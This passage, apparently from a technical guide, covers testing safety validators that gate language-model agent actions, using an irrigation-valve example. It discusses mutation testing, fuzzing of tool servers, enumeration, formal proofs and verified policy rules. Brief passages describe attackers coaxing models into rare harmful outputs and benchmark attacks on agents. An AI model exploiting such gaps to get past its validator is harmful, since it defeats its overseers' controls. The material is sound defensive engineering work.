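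They also measured a mutation score, the share of faulty copies of a program that its tests detect. A mutation tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect a copy if they pass on the original and fail on the copy. The table gives the results for the code that depends on model output.

| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
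|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 41% | 34% |

Even Kimi Code's tests, which ran nearly every line, missed more than a quarter of the deliberate faults. A test can run a line without checking its result. For example, a legal command for valve 2 runs the comparison with the upper limit, but the command passes whether that limit is 4 or 40.

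Code coverage also doesn't detect missing checks. If the programmer forgot the upper limit on valve numbers, there is no branch for it, and a test suite can reach 100% branch coverage without ever sending valve 7. Hamlet and Taylor call missing logic the most common programmer mistake and say that classes derived from the specification are particularly good at finding it. Contract coverage and code coverage are therefore best used together, because contract coverage leads the tester to checks that should exist, while code coverage leads to repairs and error handlers that the contract doesn't mention.

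Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that generates better tests for this code. It found 122 faults in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, so the gaps in coverage had left real faults undetected. In a separate trial on 250 past faults in the agents, its tests detected 43, compared with 2 for the best existing tool, but still missed the other 207.

### Breaking the validator on purpose

Mutation testing turns fault injection around. The fault is now in the validator, and the tester wants to know whether the list of bad outputs exposes it. The gate-off control is a crude version because it disables every check at once. Smaller faults are more informative:

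| Change to the validator | Effect on the irrigation table |
|---|---|
| Highest valve number becomes 5 | case 5 exposes it, because valve 5 gets through |
| 600 seconds is no longer allowed | case 3 exposes it, because a legal command fails |
| Valve numbers may be text, such as `"2"` | no case exposes it |
| "More than 600" becomes "601 or more" | no case can expose it, because the rules agree for whole numbers |

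The third change calls for a new case. The fourth isn't a fault, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean that cases are missing.

The result also depends on what the tester compares. If someone removes the check for duplicate names, the valve still stays shut in case 18, so a tester can detect the change only by comparing the reasons for rejection.

Zhang and colleagues used this approach on their ordering agent. Their suite has 238 cases in 23 groups, each for one part of the agent, and runs without a language model. The main run of 225 cases takes 2.39 seconds, so it can run after every change to the code. They then broke seven parts of the agent, one at a time. Four of the results were:

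| Deliberate fault | Fall in the overall pass rate | Fall in the part's own group |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for off-topic requests never rejects | 1.7 points | 36 points |
| Escalation rule never escalates | 4.6 points | 50 points |
| Security scan allows everything | 5.0 points | 63 points |
| Requests are no longer split into sub-goals | 5.9 points | 91 points |

The overall pass rate barely shows the damage because each group is small. The fault made 4 of the off-topic filter's 11 cases fail, which is 36% of that group but only 1.7% of all 238 cases. An owner could easily dismiss a drop from 100% to 98.3%, although the filter no longer rejected anything. Similarly, a validator that lost its check for unknown fields would still pass 19 of the 20 cases in the irrigation table, so a report should give the result for each condition.

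Zhang and colleagues note that they wrote each group to test one part, so its failure when that part breaks is expected. The more interesting finding is that the other groups' results mostly stayed the same, except when the broken part supplied data to many others. Breaking the part that identifies menu items lowered the overall rate by 26.5 points and changed the results of nine groups.

The experiment excluded the safety validator from fault injection as a matter of policy, so it doesn't show how many validator faults the suite would catch. For the irrigation tester, the validator is the most important part to break, and breaking it is harmless when a mock replaces the valve driver.

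They also restored two real faults from the agent's past, but neither changed the result of any group because the suite had no cases for the affected behaviour. The suite also had no cases for a third real fault, which had made the agent ignore customers' confirmations in about half of the rounds during the affected period. To make such gaps visible, the suite marks a group with no cases as "uncovered" rather than 100%. Four of the 23 groups had this mark.

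Zhang and colleagues use the agent's current behaviour as the expected result, so a pass shows only that the behaviour is unchanged, not that it is correct. They describe the suite as a drift detector. The irrigation table avoids this limitation because its expected results come from the contract.

### When a clean result goes out of date

A failure rate estimated from the old model's replies no longer applies once the model is replaced, though the test result for a fixed bad output stays the same. The new model may also write its commands in a format that triggers untested parser code, as the Claude models' XML might have done in APEXA.

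A new parser may treat borderline outputs differently, so the tester has to rerun every case that starts as text. A new schema or contract changes the expected results. For example, if the owner installs a fifth valve, the command for valve 5 becomes legal, and the table needs a case for valve 6.

An earlier test result also no longer applies after a fault is repaired, because the repaired program is a different program. Hamlet and Taylor add that the test cases that exposed a fault lose their significance once the fault is fixed. The remaining faults also tend to be harder to trigger. In data that Butler and Finelli cite from an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input over six recorded stages of repair, so tests that easily found the early bugs would rarely have found the later ones.

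An attacker can make any failure rate unreliable, even when the program stays the same. Suppose one reply in 100,000 would open the wrong valve. At one reply an hour, this would happen by chance about once in 11 years. But an attacker who finds such a reply, and can make the model repeat it, can open the valve every hour. The 3/n bound assumes that future outputs come from the same source as the test cases, while an attacker looks for outputs the tester missed.

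A report on a bounded campaign should therefore name the version and list the cases, and claim no more than those cases support. If the irrigation table had also exposed 27 of 30 deliberately broken validators, an accurate report would be: "In version 1.4, none of the 16 bad outputs on our list led to a call to the valve driver within 13 minutes, while all 4 legal commands led to one. The same list exposed 27 of the 30 faults we put into the validator. We chose the cases by hand, so the results don't give a failure rate for other outputs."

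## Ways to cover more than the tested inputs

The irrigation table covers 20 outputs that a person thought of. A tester can cover more by using a program to generate bad outputs, checking every command that the valves can receive, proving that the validator is correct for all inputs, or making bad commands impossible to carry out. The guarantees get stronger in that order but tend to cover less of the pipeline.

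### Generated inputs

Every case in the table has its own expected result. Property-based testing replaces these results with a property, a statement that must hold for every input, so that a program can generate the inputs. For the garden, the property is that every command at the valve lies in the accept set, which is the set of all commands that the validator can ever pass to the actuator. Under the irrigation contract, this set should contain only the 2,404 legal commands, and fewer while a valve is open. The test program needs its own list of legal commands, because if it relied on the validator to identify them, it would repeat the validator's mistakes.

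Fuzzing also runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, traditionally to make it crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which code each input runs and makes further changes to the inputs that reached new code. A fuzzer that checks the property can also find a reply that opens the wrong valve without causing a crash.

Purely random text rarely gets past the parser, so a better generator starts with a valid command and edits it. Unlike the one-change table, it can combine edits, which exposes faults such as the bracket repair that skips the validator. Exposing that fault requires a reply with both a missing bracket and an illegal value. If the generator independently makes each of these edits in a tenth of its replies, one reply in 100 contains both, and 300 replies give a 95% chance of finding the fault.

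The failing reply may contain a lot of irrelevant material:

```
{"note": ["dry", [3, 1]], "action": "open", "valve": 83, "delay": 20, "seconds": 412
```

Shrinking simplifies such a case automatically. The test program deletes a piece of the reply, runs the pipeline again, and keeps the deletion only if an illegal command still reaches the valve. In this example it ends with:

```
{"action":"open","valve":8,"seconds":4
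```

The test still fails after shrinking removes the extra fields, so they didn't cause the failure. Shrinking can reduce 83 to 8 but not to 3, because valve 3 is legal. When the tester adds the final bracket by hand, the validator rejects valve 8, which suggests that the fault is in the repair code.

### The risk that remains after a quiet campaign

Suppose the fuzzer has tried 100,000 replies and no illegal command has reached a valve. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, reports that practitioners want to know what such a campaign guarantees and when they can stop. The statistical framework in *STADS* answers by treating a fuzzing campaign like a survey of species. Each generated input is a sample, and each new behaviour, such as a new path through the program, is a species. The residual risk is the probability that the next input discovers a new species. The Good-Turing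 estimator calculates it from the species that have appeared only once:

probability of a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / number of inputs

If 12 paths have each appeared once in the 100,000 replies, the estimate is 0.012%. Many paths seen only once suggest that the program has more paths the fuzzer hasn't reached. A tester could also count the inputs since the last discovery, but *STADS* finds that even the median of several such counts is unreliable.

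The estimate applies to the inputs this fuzzer generates, not to the replies a model will send. It also misses faults that share a path with correct behaviour. For example, NaN can pass a range check on the same path as a valid value such as 90 seconds, so a fuzzer that counts paths would not record it as new.

### Fuzzing real tools

In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) fuzzed the tools at the end of the pipeline. An orchestrator, the software between the model and the tools, turns the model's output into function calls. It may check that an argument is text but not that the text makes sense for the tool being called, and the tool may be written on the assumption that its arguments have already been checked. Ananto and colleagues therefore treated every argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile.

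A file tool can read a file outside its permitted folder and still return normally, so *ToFu* derives the expected behaviour from the tool's description, such as a requirement that a path must lie "within the workspace". A language model reads the description, selects from 74 prepared checks and writes the first inputs. Ordinary code then varies those inputs and determines whether the tool has failed a check, partly by recording the files, network connections and processes that Python tools open.

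*ToFu* reported 508 possible bugs in programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Ananto and colleagues removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates by hand, which left 253 reproducible bugs in 118 of the 273 programs. This is a reason to fuzz the garden's valve driver too, since it may not check anything its description promises.

*ToFu* found 231 of the 253 bugs by fuzzing each tool for 60 seconds. Longer runs on 34 of the programs found the other 22, between 111 seconds and 70 minutes after the start. Failure to reach the tool's own logic was a bigger limit than time. In about 63% of the programs where another analyser reported a problem and *ToFu* didn't, the program failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before that logic ran.

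Three repeated runs of *ToFu* found 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Which bugs a run finds depends partly on chance, so a tester should save every failing reply as a fixed test case instead of relying on the fuzzer to find it again. *ToFu* also tests one call at a time and would miss a fault that needs two commands in sequence. Four of the tested programs affected the computer that ran the experiment, one by deleting files outside its workspace, so anyone testing an irrigation system should fuzz it with a mock or simulated driver.

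### Searching within a budget

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a method for detecting faults that depend on a sequence of events. The framework records each run as a message-action trace, a list of every message, tool call and memory access. Some of its contracts apply to a single step and others to the whole run. For example, a whole-run contract that limits each bed to 1,200 seconds of water a day would catch six 600-second waterings of the same bed in one day.

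The framework then searches for the cheapest disturbance that makes a run break such a rule. The cost of a disturbance at one step is:

cost = a × changed tokens + b × faults switched on + c × size of the change to a response

The tester chooses the weights a, b and c, and a budget for the whole run. With a weight of 1 per token, 5 per fault and a budget of 8, the search could delay one valve-state lookup and change three tokens. That might be enough to find a case where the validator approves two valve openings because the first hasn't taken effect yet. The framework saves the random seed, the stored tool responses and the schedule of faults, so the tester can replay the failure.

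The budget keeps disturbances small and makes results comparable, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a failure that small disturbances could cause. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and an attacker can ignore them. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well the search works in practice.

Generated inputs can exercise the whole pipeline, including the parser and the error handlers, but they don't cover cases the generator doesn't produce. They also can't reveal a wrong contract, because the property being tested comes from that contract. For example, a command for bed 3, which is wet, satisfies the property just as a command for bed 2, which is dry, does.

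### Every command that the valve can receive

Nobody can test every possible reply, but the irrigation agent's valves can receive only 2,404 different commands. The valves have five possible states: all shut, or one of the four open. That gives 12,020 pairs of state and command, which a computer can check in about 12 seconds at a millisecond each.

| Valve state | Command | Pairs | Expected result |
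|---|---|---|---|
| all shut | any legal command | 2,404 | accept |
| one open | close any valve | 16 | accept |
| one open | open a different valve | 7,200 | reject |
| one open | open the same valve again | 2,400 | the contract doesn't say |

The last row shows that a complete list can also expose gaps in the contract. The contract prohibits opening another valve while one is open, but it doesn't define what happens when the model reopens the same valve. If the second command restarts the timer, the model can keep watering bed 2 indefinitely using only legal commands. The owner has to define this case before anyone can call the validator correct.

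The 12,020 pairs cover all replies only if the dispatcher builds each command anew from checked fields:

```
function dispatch(record):
    action  = entry in ["open", "close"] equal to record.action
    valve   = entry in [1, 2, 3, 4] equal to record.valve
    seconds = entry in [1, 2, ..., 600] equal to record.seconds

# for "open" only
    if an entry is missing: stop
    command = new command from action, valve, seconds
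    if allowed(command, valve state): driver.run(command)
```

The driver receives only values from the program's own lists, so any reply, however strange, produces either one of the 2,404 commands or nothing. If the dispatcher forwarded the original text instead, that text could include a duplicate valve number or an unknown field, and the tester would again have too many possible texts to cover. The final check must also depend only on the new command and the valve state. If it failed open after 50 milliseconds, for instance, a very long reply could change the verdict, and the 12,020 results would no longer apply.

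The enumeration shows which commands can reach the valve, but not whether they match the reply. A Python version of the code above would treat `true` as equal to 1 and open valve 1. A parser that picks the wrong object from a reply would also produce a legal command, so the tester still needs malformed texts to test the parser.

Sequences of commands quickly become too numerous to enumerate. The roughly 5.8 million sequences of two commands take 1.6 hours at the same speed, but sequences of three take 161 days. Enumeration is also impractical for an actuator that accepts free text, such as an email program or the label on Yang's lamp.

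### Unsafe actions in a power grid

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used enumeration to compare gates for a simulated power grid. The grid starts with overloaded lines, and a language model proposes actions to relieve them. The gate tries each action on a copy of the simulator before allowing it. A gate that required a fully repaired grid after every action would block the first step of any multi-step repair, so the gate needs a rule for what counts as progress.

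The researchers listed all 558 physically unsafe single actions in their set of grid situations and counted how many each rule allowed. They did the same for 11,311 unsafe actions in a simulation of buildings with batteries.

| Rule for admitting an action | Power grid (558 unsafe) | Buildings (11,311 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| total violation doesn't rise | 108 | 7,204 |
| largest violation doesn't rise | 46 | 6,761 |
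| number of violations, then their total, doesn't rise | 88 | 7,650 |
| no new violation | 258 | 432 |
| no new violation, and no existing one gets worse | 0 | 0 |

A single score can hide a dangerous change. If two lines have overloads of 10 each, an action that changes them to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line. The rule against new violations also allows this action because the same two lines remain overloaded. Only the rule in the last row, which *SiLR* uses, compares each line separately.

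The model repaired the grid in all 120 test runs with this gate, so the gate did not reach zero unsafe actions by blocking everything. With the gate that required a full repair at once, the model never succeeded.

The zeros are exact for the listed actions, but the percentages depend on how Zhou and colleagues assembled the list, so they don't show how often an agent would propose such an action. For the buildings, a check independent of the gate decided which actions were unsafe, so that zero is particularly informative. The rule also lets an existing overload grow by 5% at each step, to allow for coarse controls. Eight steps could raise an overload by 48%, which a list of single actions can't show. All of this assumes the real grid would react exactly like the simulated copy.

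### Proof about the validator

A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could list. For example, it could establish that the irrigation validator never accepts a valve number outside 1 to 4.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, prove a much more general statement about a validator for tool calls. They write policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The validator allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

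- at least one rule permits the call
- the call meets every requirement that applies
- no applicable rule forbids it
- every relevant check finishes without an error

The theorem states that for every policy and situation, an allowed call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. The rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the validator doesn't need a new proof for each call.

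On a simulated customer service benchmark, agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids when they ran without the validator, and none when they ran with it. Average task success was 72.7% without the validator. It fell to 70.9% when the validator's refusals included an explanation, which was not a significant change, and to 68.9% when they didn't.

The theorem assumes that the validator receives accurate information about the environment and that every consequential call passes through it. The theorem also covers only the rules someone formalised. When a language model judged the same conversations against the benchmark's full written policy, it found violations in 9.7% of episodes without the validator and in 5.6% to 6.5% with it. The judge makes mistakes, but many of the violations it found with the validator in place probably involve requirements that the formal policy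 leaves out.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) state in *Agenra* that their proof covers only the validator's core, which is also in Lean. They trust without proof the Python code that translates the policy, carries data to and from the core, and calls the tools. In the garden, a proved validator could receive valve 2 while unproved code sends valve 3 to the driver.

Their email example shows the effect of a missing rule. The agent is allowed to send Alice the public part of a report once. The original policy required the content to be public and the address to be correct, but it didn't require the content to come from the report, so the agent could send Alice unrelated public text. The researchers added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. Text from another source could still get through if that tool had processed it, so they needed another rule to block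 it. The core enforced each policy correctly, but it couldn't detect rules that the policy's author had left out.

### Checking rules that a model wrote

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) verifies a more modest property, that each rule can work with the available tools. A language model turns a written policy into candidate rules, and ordinary code then checks them. For example, the model turned the instruction to authenticate a customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it. The checker removes such deadlocks and rejects rules that read an argument their tool doesn't have.

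These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline policy and 13% of the 53 for a retail policy. After merging duplicates and dropping rules that appeared in too few samples, *NOMOS* had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules to enforce. It checks each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other.

The checks also don't establish that a rule matches the policy. In a trial with a telecom policy, the instruction to confirm that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a rule banning payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found this mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task.

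To measure the effect, they compared all calls that changed data with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, *NOMOS* | Retail, no gate | *NOMOS*, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed at first attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in first-attempt success was statistically significant, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row. The gate is deterministic, yet 40 retail calls still broke a policy rule. In 21 of them, the relevant policy clause had never been made into a *NOMOS* rule; verification made the existing rules workable but did not fill the gaps between them.

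### What a gate can enforce

A validator that can only allow or block each action cannot enforce every policy. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves which policies it can enforce if it must stop every violation without interfering with permitted behaviour. The policy must be a safety property, meaning that every violation becomes definite at a particular step. The validator also needs enough memory to recognise whether the next action would be that step.

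The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. No step definitely violates the rule, because the confirmation might still come. If the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation follows, but if it blocks the payment, it also blocks payments that would have been confirmed.

Similarly, an irrigation validator can't guarantee that a model which opens a valve will later send a command to close it. The contract avoids this problem by including the duration in the opening command, so the driver can close the valve by itself. The guarantee then depends on the driver's timer, which a proof about the validator doesn't cover. To enforce a daily limit on water, the validator also needs memory, because it has to add up the durations of earlier commands.

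Ray also considers conditions that only a fallible judge can assess, such as whether an email contains private data. For a fixed decision based on given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and needless blocks, and adding software that uses the same information cannot improve it. A more sophisticated validator would therefore be no better at detecting a stuck moisture sensor if it had no other information.

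### Removing the capability

The strongest protection is to make the bad action impossible, whatever the command. An owner who never wants two valves open can install a selector switch that connects power to only one valve at a time. No reply can then open a second valve through that circuit.

In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) use "latitude" to mean the range of options a model may choose from. They say that a system can restrict latitude only with a mechanism independent of the model, which rules out an instruction in the prompt. For rare but serious errors, they want a mechanism that someone has verified independently. They show why a model's own judgement isn't enough with a running example in which GPT-4, now an old model, accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans for rearranging blocks when researchers asked it to check them.

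Software can remove capabilities too, but the program has to reject invalid values before converting them to the smaller interface. For example, a two-bit field holds only the values 0 to 3, which stand for valves 1 to 4, so it can't represent valve 7. But if the program subtracts 1 from the valve number and keeps only the last two bits, 7 becomes 2 and the driver opens valve 3. The conversion has then turned an out-of-contract output into a valid-but-wrong one.

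*NOMOS* applies the same idea to rule writing. When the model could write rules freely, some came out inverted and blocked the permitted case. Yu and colleagues then limited the model to a fixed vocabulary in which it could only name a condition for blocking, and code determined the rule type. This kind of inversion disappeared, but the model could still choose the wrong condition, as in the telecom example.

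Removing a dangerous action can also make an agent less useful. In a separate benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on legitimate tasks stayed the same in the telecom part, where those tasks required no changes. Removal therefore works best when the owner can separate the dangerous action from the useful ones.

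In this experiment the tools could still change data and only the validator prevented it, so bypassing the validator would have restored that ability. A selector switch doesn't have this weakness unless someone wires a valve around it. The switch still lets a valid command water the wrong bed, because the garden needs every bed to be waterable.

### Why a proved validator still needs fault injection

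A proof applies to a description of the code and its surroundings, so it can leave faults in the garden's assembled system undetected. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, the live gate admitted one change to an order that the same rules refused when the researchers replayed the recorded conversation, a discrepancy that checking the rules alone would have missed.

Fault injection can test the assumptions that connect a proved validator to the valves:

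| Assumption | A way it can fail | Fault case |
|---|---|---|
| The validator receives what the model wrote | the parser turns `true` into 1 | inject `"valve": true` as text |
| The validator knows the current valve state | the lookup returns an old answer | open valve 4 by hand, then inject a command for valve 2 |
| The dispatcher obeys the verdict | it never reads the verdict | inject valve 7 and record the calls to the driver |
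| Every command passes through the validator | a start-up routine sends saved commands directly | save a command for valve 7 and restart |
| The installed validator is the proved one | an update restored an older version | repeat the valve 7 test on the installed program |

Each test still needs a positive control, because a proof doesn't show that the recorder was on. But if the proof covers every valve number, the tester needs few cases that vary the number and can spend the time testing the parser, restarts and the valve-state lookup instead.
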